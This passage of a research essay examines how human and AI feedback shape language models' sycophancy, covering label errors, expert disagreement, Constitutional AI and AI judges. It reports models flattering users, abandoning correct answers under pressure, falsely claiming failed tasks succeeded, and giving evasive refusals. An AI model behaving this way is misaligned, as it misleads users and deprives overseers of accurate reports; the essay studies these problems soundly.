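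Some evidence suggests that the less filtered data contains plain errors. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how a reward model's mistakes on a small trusted set of comparisons would change if a given training label counted for slightly more, and flagged labels that would increase those mistakes. Human reviewers examined 100 flagged HH-RLHF labels and judged 47 of them to be wrong. Because the method selects suspicious labels, this is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The method also depends on the judgment of whoever assembles the trusted set. To look for sycophantic labels, Min, Lee and colleagues used 171 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective, so the method detected labels that disagreed with their own idea of a good answer.

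### Errors that agreement checks miss

New raters don't reproduce the HH-RLHF labels very well either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to judge pairs from the dataset, and they matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The original crowdworkers or the new raters may have chosen almost arbitrarily on many of these pairs.

Wu also tested how firmly people hold such judgments, using a psychology method called choice blindness. Participants chose the better of two AI answers, then explained their choice on a second page. On four trials per participant, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had preferred an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other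 answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Nobody swaps answers in real labeling work, and missing a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary. Some participants who reported nothing odd still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness that something was wrong. The experiment casts more doubt on asking labelers to explain their choices as a safeguard, because explanations for unnoticed swaps were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. Detachment may even make labelers worse at keeping track of their judgments. In earlier experiments of this kind on people's own moral views, participants noticed about a third of the swaps, perhaps because people keep better track of judgments they care about.

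Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, would not reveal much of this. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after deliberately reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But training the assistant depends on the gap in score between preferred and rejected answers. The average gap halved when Wu reversed about 16% of labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Reversals did far more harm on close pairs than on easy ones, and close pairs presumably include many in which one answer is persuasive but wrong and the other is true but less appealing.

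Unlike random reversals, errors with a common cause don't tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could be such a cause. Labelers often work for the same contractors under the same incentives and monitoring, and some may move between preference work and screening disturbing material. If prolonged strain makes them favor answers that offer quick, strong validation, it will shift many labels in the same direction.

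Suppose, with invented numbers, that rested labelers choose the correcting answer about antibiotics 80% of the time and exhausted ones 40%. If half the labels come from each group, the reward model learns from a rate of

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60

Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would only estimate the 60% more precisely. Users get tired too, but they don't share a workplace, so they are less likely to be tired at the same time. This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test it but report no measured effect, and they note that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation rather than preference ranking.

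Checks on agreement can't catch an error that the raters share, whether it comes from fatigue, instructions or a common misconception. If each labeler independently picks the right answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

On a question with two possible answers, two randomly chosen labelers will agree 82% of the time whether 90% of labelers are right or only 10% are. A developer who sees that rate on the antibiotics question can't tell whether nearly all the labelers know the medicine or nearly all share the patient's mistake. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, because it also compares the labelers only with one another.

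Majority voting, one of the remedies that Sharma and colleagues mention, helps most where labelers are already fairly reliable, and it lowers accuracy on questions where a persuasive error fools most of them. If each of five labelers has a 72% chance of being right, the majority is right about 86% of the time. If the question is harder and each has a 44% chance, the majority is right only about 39% of the time.

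To tell which kind of question it is dealing with, a developer needs some answers it can trust without relying on the labelers. Wen and colleagues could measure their evaluators' mistakes only because several readers with no time limit had already settled the right answers to the questions, and the programs came with an average of 34 tests each. A developer has no such answers or tests for most of what users ask.

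## What do domain experts catch that users miss, and where do they disagree?

A developer who lacks trusted answers can pay professionals who know them. A physician should be better than a crowdworker at judging whether two drugs interact, and a lawyer should be better at interpreting the terms of a lease. But an answer can also fail without a factual error, by accepting a user's doubtful story about why a friend hasn't called or who started a quarrel. It is less clear who counts as an expert on these failures, or whether the experts would agree.

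### Endorsement that laypeople miss

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether people notice this kind of failure in emotional support. They took 2,991 posts from Reddit communities where people vent or ask for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine things an answer might do. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, sorted these into three groups, which they called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.

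An answer soothes when it treats the user's feelings as understandable, calms her or affirms her worth. It reframes when it offers another interpretation of events, explains a psychological pattern or gently challenges her moral judgment. It endorses when it agrees with her account of someone's motives or guilt, or heightens the emotion. "They clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement because it states another person's attitude as fact, while "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate" is not, because it presents the interpretation as the user's own.

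Endorse scores were almost unrelated to the other two, so an answer can comfort someone without taking her side. Endorsement isn't always sycophantic. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who describes real mistreatment may deserve agreement, but a stranger reading one post often can't tell whether the mistreatment was real.

Two AI judges scored the answers, and the main analysis covers the 8,930 that both scored successfully. The friend and therapist personas both soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed slightly less, while the therapist reframed more (by 0.22) and endorsed slightly less.

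Two raters from a university's professional counseling program then independently coded 60 of the answers. 94 U.S. adults recruited online used a simplified version of the same checklist to code 90 answers, including those 60. About three laypeople judged each answer.

| Group | Agreement between the two trained raters (κ) | Share of confirmed instances that the lay majority found | Share of confirmed absences that the lay majority recognized |
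|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

A majority of the laypeople found 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, laypeople gave the default an average of 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. A reward model fitted to those ratings would learn almost nothing about the friend's extra endorsement. Unlike users who tap thumbs-up, these laypeople had a checklist telling them what to look for and were not rating answers that endorsed their own stories.

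The human part of the study is small. The detection rate is based on 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 42% and 75%. The trained raters agreed only weakly about Endorse (κ = 0.40, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The 30 instances are those that both trained raters marked, so these raters score 100% by construction, and nobody knows how many a third trained rater would have found.

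The laypeople's average Endorse scores matched the trained raters' average about as well (κ = 0.41) as the two trained raters matched each other. Averages are steadier than single ratings, so this doesn't show that the groups are equally skilled, but the difference in skill may well be smaller than it appears from the 60%.

Chi and colleagues did not measure how endorsement affects people. Experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to worry, because participants who got endorsing replies became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize.

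### Lay and expert ratings in medicine and law

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to questions phrased the way patients ask them. The laypeople liked nearly every answer, and their ratings barely differed between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians judged those answers more accurate and complete. But they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians judged them more accurate, so lay ratings sometimes agree with physicians' judgments of accuracy.

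The panels were tiny, and the laypeople were about 25 years old on average. A layperson's low mark for clarity also isn't always an error. Accurate answers may be hard to follow because the medicine is complicated, but a patient who can't follow one has a real complaint, and a physician may not notice the jargon.

Difficult language may have made legal advice more persuasive to laypeople. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers'. The model's prose was more complex, averaging 72 on the Lix readability index against 57 for the lawyers (higher means harder), and participants may have taken complexity for quality. Lawyers also tend to hedge and present both sides, which may be good practice but gives a client less to act on. The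 result is evidence about what persuades laypeople, but it doesn't show what they overlook, because their willingness to act doesn't tell us which advice was better.

Experts also write differently from the models that users have helped to train. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) compared clinicians' replies to patients' messages with drafts by language models. Across three datasets, 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms and 30% asked about medications. Among drafts by three small models without special adaptation, 2% asked about symptoms and 5% about medications. 89% of these drafts gave a medical assessment, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies.

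In two of the datasets, the clinicians wrote with the researchers' list of themes as a guide, which probably raised the number of questions. But the difference is large, and user ratings are unlikely to close it. Meta's developers found that people tend not to give a thumbs-up when an assistant asks a clarifying question. A physician might well ask the woman with the cold which tablets she has and whether she has ever reacted badly to an antibiotic, which she may find tiresome when she only wanted a yes.

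### How expert judgment becomes a reward

Physicians, like other raters, can't read every answer a model produces during training, but they can write a rubric once and let an AI judge check each answer against it. Suppose a physician's rubric for the leftover antibiotics gives 8 points for saying that antibiotics don't act on cold viruses, 5 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for a supportive tone, and subtracts 10 for encouraging the user to take the tablets. Answer A, which agrees warmly, gets 2 − 10 = −8. Answer B gets 8 + 5 + 2 = 15, and would still get 13 if it were curt. In reinforcement learning, these totals can replace the reward model's scores.

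Unlike a vote between two answers, a rubric makes the rater's reasons explicit. It also sets how much accuracy counts relative to warmth, which the physician's medical training doesn't teach her to decide. If she had given tone 25 points instead of 2, the warm but mistaken answer would score 15 and beat the curt correction.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a large set of health conversations with rubrics of this kind. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and 262 physicians took part. HealthBench is a test, but the same scoring can serve as a reward in training. In OpenAI's own check, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and agreement between physicians and the AI grader, GPT-4.1, was in the same range.

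Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, went through 60,896 judgments in which a physician had decided whether an answer met a given criterion. At least one physician dissented in 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, so they agreed roughly 77.5% of the time. This sounds better than it is, because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who said "met" at that rate without reading anything would agree in

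0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

of cases. Correcting for this leaves

κ ≈ (0.775 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36

which lies between the 0.26 for Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers and the 0.46 for InstructGPT's labelers. The tasks differ, so the ranking means little, but professional training has plainly not made agreement automatic.

A HealthBench score measures how well answers meet criteria that physicians approved. Some criteria are factual, so the score partly measures accuracy. But when Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria, about 70% were normative by majority vote, meaning that they concern what a good answer ought to do. The models agreed only moderately, so this share is uncertain. A model trained on such a rubric learns a profession's standards as well as its knowledge, but the AI judge that scores its answers may apply those standards imperfectly. *AI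 Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a more direct use of clinicians. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the model's answers or advised on the approach. They had professional knowledge of the users' difficulties, unlike the testers who had felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. OpenAI wrote guides describing ideal and undesired behavior, which it calls taxonomies, and outside experts reviewed its definitions.

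One published example shows the behavior OpenAI wanted. A frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model soothes him without endorsing his belief, to use Chi and colleagues' terms. It acknowledges his fear but tells him that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts" and suggests people he could talk to.

The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. The reduction was 39% in conversations about severe symptoms such as psychosis, 52% in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% in those where users seemed emotionally reliant on the assistant. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers. That is about the same as the 73% OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's ordinary labelers, although those labelers compared answers with each other, while the clinicians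 marked them as desirable or undesirable.

These figures measure clinicians' approval. They don't show whether users recovered or came to hold fewer false beliefs. In OpenAI's automated test, compliance with its mental health taxonomies rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. Failures therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, compared with the 39% drop the clinicians found. The two drops can't be compared directly because the baselines and conversations differ. But OpenAI used the taxonomies both to teach the model and to grade it, which alone would tend to produce a bigger gain on the automated test.

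Changes of this kind don't necessarily reduce users' approval. In later work on recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time, OpenAI found that in everyday chats there was no meaningful user preference between answers with and without what it calls safety summaries. This is little evidence of how users would react in sensitive conversations, where they might well mind.

Like OpenAI, the legal and tax publisher Thomson Reuters hired specialists when it built its own model by further training an open one. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a total development cost of about $40 million, including payments to these experts. The final training run of the larger model cost less than $450,000, and most of the rest went on research, engineering and experiments.

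The company also designed rewards for faithful use of sources and accurate citation. Legal answers are unusual in having parts that readers can check, which an answer to someone in distress lacks. Experts may disagree about whether a legal argument is persuasive, but anyone with access to the records can check whether a cited case exists, and a careful reader can often check whether it supports the claim.

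### Three psychiatrists, three standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only expert opinion is available. They wrote prompts on conditions ranging from ADHD to psychosis, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the imagined user described them. Four language models produced 360 answers. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practicing on examples. Each then rated every answer on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm, using five-point scales with written descriptions.

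The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers. A value below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor. Across the eight qualities, the values ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly the answer states what an AI can and can't do. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled value from 0.269 to 0.525, which still counts only as "fair".

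The experts' agreement on boundaries was worse than chance (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.203). One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

The psychiatrists disagreed a good deal about every topic, and somewhat more about those where a mistake could do the most damage. Their ratings lay on average 0.598 points from the group's mean for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm, though the figure for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations was marginally higher, at 0.602.

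Interviews afterwards suggested why the experts disagreed. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm even if they offered little therapy. Expert B cared about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Since an AI can't know these, C gave high marks for boundaries only when the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and pointed towards professional help, which is also a defensible position for a psychiatrist.

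Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, so interviews held after the ratings deserve some suspicion. But C's stated rule closely fits C's ratings on boundaries. It is less certain that the philosophies explain the ratings on the other seven qualities.

The panel was also small, and all three psychiatrists had trained in the United States. Each rated every answer only once, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent. It could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies twice agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time. The paper by Jafari and colleagues also describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. This makes the psychiatrists'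 overall averages hard to interpret, though it doesn't affect the ratings for boundaries.

HealthBench seems at first to contradict the idea that physicians have settled philosophies. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physician identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and that removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. About 82% of the variation was specific to the case, after accounting for the physician and the criterion.

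The two results can both be true. Physician identity in this analysis captures only whether a physician is strict or lenient overall, so it would miss someone who is strict about disclaimers but lenient about tone. HealthBench also asks for a yes or no on a specific criterion, which leaves less room for a rater's own philosophy than a five-point scale for empathy does. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," but much of general medicine does have facts to appeal to.

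Clinicians also disagree in ordinary primary care. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians reply to the same 40 patient messages and estimated that starting from another clinician's reply would save a clinician 24% of the editing, about the same as starting from the best language model's draft (26%). The clinicians agreed much more on the kinds of things to say than on the details. They diverged sharply on contingency plans, the advice about what to do if things get worse, because some thought such plans burden patients more than they help. Physicians grading an answer about a cold might therefore disagree on whether it should include the warning signs.

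### What averaging does to opposed experts

Developers usually combine experts' judgments by averaging scores or pooling votes. This works well if the experts apply the same standard and their errors are random. But if one expert gives an answer 4 for boundaries because it recommends seeing a professional, and another gives it 2 because it doesn't disclose that it came from an AI, the average of 3 matches neither expert's standard.

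Part of this problem disappears if the experts compare answers instead of scoring them. A strict rater who gives two answers 2 and 3 and a lenient one who gives them 4 and 5 both prefer the second. Their difference in strictness lowers the reliability figures but doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on which answer each rater prefers. The three psychiatrists might therefore rank answers more alike than their scores suggest, although comparisons don't help when experts want different things from an answer.

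Suppose a user says she can't see the point of going on, and the model writes four possible answers. In "Refer", it gives a crisis line and urges her to call it now. In "Talk", it asks what has happened and suggests one manageable step. In "Disclose", it says it is an AI and not a professional, then asks who is around her. "Blend" combines a little of all three. The scores below are invented, and the experts are loosely modeled on the three philosophies.

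| Expert's priority | Refer | Talk | Disclose | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Engagement | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Context | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

Each expert is perfectly consistent and has a clear favorite. Blend has the highest average score, although no expert would choose it and all three consider it mediocre.

Pairwise votes give the same winner. Blend beats Refer by two votes to one, because only the safety-minded expert prefers Refer, and it beats the other two answers by the same margin. A reward model fitted to these votes puts Blend ahead of each rival by

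ln((2/3)/(1/3)) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

points, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards it. Hiring a thousand experts divided equally among the three philosophies would leave the figure where it is.

Blend may be a reasonable choice, because no expert rates it below 3, while every other answer gets a 1 from at least one expert. If a 1 means that the expert considers the answer dangerous, a cautious developer might prefer Blend. Jafari and colleagues object that nobody chose the compromise, and that it may not correspond to any coherent approach to care. Whether this matters seems to depend on which approaches are combined. An answer can give a crisis number and also ask what happened, but it can't both hand the user over to someone else immediately and keep her talking.

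### Would stricter guidelines help?

One line in a guideline could end the dispute about boundaries by requiring every passing answer to tell the user she is talking to an AI. A and C would then hardly ever differ, and the reliability figures would look excellent, but neither psychiatrist would have changed their mind. Whoever wrote the guideline would have decided, for every user, whether such reminders do more good than harm. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may keep people from relying too much on an AI but may also drive away those with nowhere else to turn, so each choice would harm different users.

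The researchers doubt that longer training sessions would help, because experts who talk until they agree may end up reporting the group's opinion instead of their own professional judgment. They may be right, but they tested only one 90-minute session. Some apparent differences in philosophy may be different readings of a vague scale, which more discussion could legitimately clear up.

In HealthBench, a good deal of disagreement seems to have a more ordinary cause. For part of the dataset, a separate group decision by physicians had labeled each conversation by the kind of uncertainty it involved. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the rates of disagreement:

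| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians were no more or less likely to disagree when the medical question was unsettled, presumably because they can agree that an answer should admit what nobody knows. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement. A physician who doesn't know the patient's age or other medicines has to guess, and two physicians may guess differently. Expert B described the same difficulty in rating answers about mental health.

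If adding the missing information brought disagreement down to the level of the other cases, the overall rate in this part of the dataset would fall from about 19% to 13%. This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, and most of the variation between cases would remain unexplained. Rewriting the criteria would probably help less. More normative wording did produce more disagreement, but wording, criterion length and answer length together explained only about 1% of the variation.

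Giving raters extra context would make them more consistent, but the assistant still wouldn't have that context. In a real conversation it has to ask, and whether it should ask was what physicians disagreed about most in HealthBench, splitting on 30% of cases about seeking context. A guideline could require raters to reward questions whenever a missing fact would change the advice. Adopting that rule means deciding how much trouble a user should put up with for a safer answer, and medical knowledge can inform that decision but can't settle it.

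Guidelines are least troubling when they record facts. For example, evidence independent of both users and physicians supports a rule against recommending antibiotics for a cold, so neither loses anything when raters follow it. But clinicians disagree about whether every answer about a cold must list the warning signs. If a guideline requires the list, raters who follow it will agree with each other whether or not the list helps patients.

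To keep the disagreement visible, Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating, and that developers store the ratings by approach instead of merging them. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to ratings from clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger. A general-purpose assistant is harder to tune this way because its developer doesn't know whether a user who mentions feeling hopeless is in immediate danger or wants help coping with a bad week.

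## Does an AI judge with written principles avoid the raters' bias?

After seeing psychiatrists apply three different standards, a developer may prefer to write down one standard and have a language model apply it to every answer. The model doesn't get tired and has no conduct of its own to defend. But it learned from text people wrote, and often from their ratings too, so it may have picked up their preference for answers that agree with them.

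### Constitutional AI step by step

The best-known method of this kind is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aims to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers are harmful. It has two stages, each with its own set of 16 written principles.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to elicit something harmful. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The software then prompts the model to criticize its answer according to a principle, for instance by pointing out anything dangerous or illegal. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy. When prompted to rewrite its answer, it advises against hacking. The software goes through this cycle four times per request, choosing a principle at random each time. A pretrained model then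 learns to imitate the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it stays useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first.

In the second stage, an AI judge takes over the crowdworkers' job. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each request. The judge, a separate language model, is given the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers, labeled (A) and (B). Under one of the principles, the judge should choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The software reads the probabilities the judge assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as its next output, and the reward model trains on those probabilities.

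Suppose a judge compares the two answers about antibiotics and gives (A), the warm and mistaken one, a probability of 0.12 and (B), the correction, 0.48, with the rest spread over other words. (These numbers are invented.) Dividing each by their sum gives

P(A) = 0.12/0.60 = 0.20 and P(B) = 0.48/0.60 = 0.80

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits this pair best when it scores B above A by

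ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39

points. One reading of the judge therefore has the same effect as 100 human raters who split 80 to 20. If the developer recorded only the winner, nothing in this pair would stop the difference in scores from growing forever. Bai and colleagues got much better results with probabilities than with bare winners, which they put down to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

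The researchers also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before choosing. This improved its choices, but after writing an argument for B, the judge would give B a probability close to 100%. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A 99% probability for B would become 60%, and the best-fitting difference in scores would fall from about 4.6 points to 0.4. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

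### What the first AI judge didn't decide

Bai and colleagues used the AI judge only for harmlessness. Crowdworkers still judged helpfulness, and the reward model learned from 135,296 of their comparisons and 182,831 of the judge's. The woman with the cold is asking for ordinary help, so in the original method crowdworkers would have compared the two answers she might get. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer such crowdworkers chose. The original experiments are therefore poor evidence on whether AI feedback reduces sycophancy.

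AI feedback did avoid a different bias, one toward evasive answers. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers to judge answers by harmlessness alone, and they rewarded evasions such as "I can't answer that". An assistant trained on their choices could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation. The assistant trained on AI feedback was almost never evasive and explained its objections instead. But Anthropic had given the first crowdworkers a poor question. It told the crowdworkers who compared the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two harmless answers, and giving the first group that instruction might have worked too.

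Training for too long with the new method also caused the assistant to answer most hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When one user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the assistant firmly said they are not, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." This resembles the "Sending Love" that Meta's model learned from heart emojis, though here no user had rewarded the reassurance.

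### What developers have disclosed since

Developers have since used AI feedback for judgments that Bai and colleagues left to people. Anthropic says its January 2026 constitution plays a crucial role in training and is the final authority on its vision for Claude. According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution consisted mainly of explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one relies more on judgment about the situation. The new constitution also addresses flattery. Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Axios that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for a person, if it isn't harsh.

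Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic studied how people push back, such as by flooding Claude with one-sided detail, and built artificial scenarios from these patterns. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution.

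After the new training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance in a stress test, where the model continues a real conversation in which an earlier version had already given in. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training, because many other things changed between the models. Selecting conversations on which earlier versions had failed may also exaggerate the improvement. Claude was the judge in training, and automated graders based on Claude measured sycophancy afterwards, so the result would not show any sycophancy that both fail to recognize.

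OpenAI took a similar step after withdrawing its flattering update. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card doesn't specify whether people or a model did the scoring, though the number of answers involved in reinforcement learning suggests a model did. On OpenAI's test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. If similar graders produced the reward and the test results, some of this gain may reflect what those graders count as sycophancy.

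The same document reports that the main GPT-5 model gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o on typical ChatGPT requests. A grading model with web access picked out factual claims from the answers and checked them. When people checked the claims independently, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and OpenAI says that where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch more real errors. The grader could look things up, unlike the crowdworkers whom Sharma and colleagues asked about misconceptions.

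OpenAI also deliberately broke the tools that one of its models needed for some tasks, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. In tests with a broken browsing tool, the new model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. In the study by Williams and colleagues, simulated users had rewarded an assistant for claiming that a failed booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the failure. OpenAI had broken the tools itself, so it knew the tasks couldn't be finished and could base the reward on that fact, whether a person or an AI did the judging.

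Neither company compared its model with one trained on people's judgments of the same answers. The figures are good evidence that a developer can train against sycophancy when it chooses to measure it, but not that an AI judge does this better than well-instructed people would.

### What equal win rates show

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a direct comparison in an older experiment, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 model on either human labels or labels from a much larger PaLM 2, then asked people to judge the results.

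| People's judgment of the trained model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those of the SFT model | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they preferred the AI-labeled model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Neither result differs reliably from a tie. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

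But the fact that people like the results of human and AI feedback equally doesn't show that the two are equally truthful. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI judge does, and ask how closely the two match. A judge that matched people perfectly would also reproduce their fondness for flattery.

In an invented example, two models answer 100 requests, and the user is mistaken in 20 of them. One model always corrects the user, the other always agrees, and they are equally good on the other 80. If evaluators prefer the agreeable answer in 12 of the 20 cases, the truthful model wins 40 + 8 = 48 comparisons and the flattering one wins 52. AI feedback would therefore seem slightly worse than human feedback if it had trained the truthful model and slightly better if it had trained the flattering one, and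 either result could be mistaken for a tie.

Lee and colleagues briefly examined accuracy. They noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes made things up when the model trained on AI labels did not, such as stating that a post's writer was 20 years old. Annotators then ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote each one, and the scores did not differ significantly. With so few pairs, only a large difference would have shown up, and a model seldom has the chance to flatter anyone's beliefs in a summary.

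A less noticed experiment, in which the judge and the assistant started as the same model, is more relevant to sycophancy. People still preferred the trained version's helpful answers to the baseline's 66% of the time. The judge started with no information that the assistant lacked, so rating answers must have drawn on something the model had not applied when writing them.

### Judging an argument and taking part in it

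A model that gives in to a user may still be able to recognize the better answer. If so, training it on its own judgments could make it less likely to give in. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models have this ability. They took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and had eight models answer them with written reasoning. For each model, they then selected questions on which another model had given a different answer, balanced so that the first model was right on about half and the other model was right on the rest.

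In the judge condition, the model saw the question, its own earlier answer and the opposing answer in a single message, and had to pick the more accurate one. In the conversational conditions, a user responded to the model's answer with either the full opposing argument or a bare assertion such as "The answer should be C." The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column assumes that the model starts out right exactly half the time and always ends up with one of the two answers.

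| How the model meets the opposing answer | Gives up a right answer | Gives up a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a judge, side by side | 31% | 56% | 62% |
| From a user, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% |
| From a user, as a bare assertion | 76% | 93% | 59% |

Models gave up a right answer far less often when judging than when a user insisted without giving an argument. Llama 3.3 did so 43% of the time as a judge and 98% of the time when a user merely insisted. GPT-4o mini was an exception, giving up more right answers as a judge (36%) than when a user presented the full argument (27%).

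The gain in accuracy is much smaller. For the judge condition, it works out as

0.5 × 0.690 + 0.5 × 0.557 ≈ 0.62

where 0.690 is the share of right answers that the model kept and 0.557 the share of wrong ones that it corrected. An insistent user makes models drop nearly all their answers, including the wrong ones, and on these questions the wrong ones needed dropping. A judging model resists pressure better but also keeps 44% of its own mistakes. As with the crowdworkers, detachment removes a reason to give in without supplying any knowledge. These were questions on which models disagreed, so a judge would presumably do better on easier ones. The antibiotics question should be among them, and there resistance to pressure matters more, because the model probably knows the answer and the user is the one who is wrong.

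Models treat personal disputes, which have no answer key, in much the same way. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Each model first commented on the actions of "the narrator" under five versions of the instruction, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The model then received the same post as a message from a user. In one post, a juror pushed for a conviction without telling anyone that they recognized the defendant as someone who had behaved badly in college. As an outside evaluator, a model called this a severe breach of duty. When the juror was the user, the model said that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When it also knew that the user had been feeling sad, it said that some satisfaction at the outcome was understandable.

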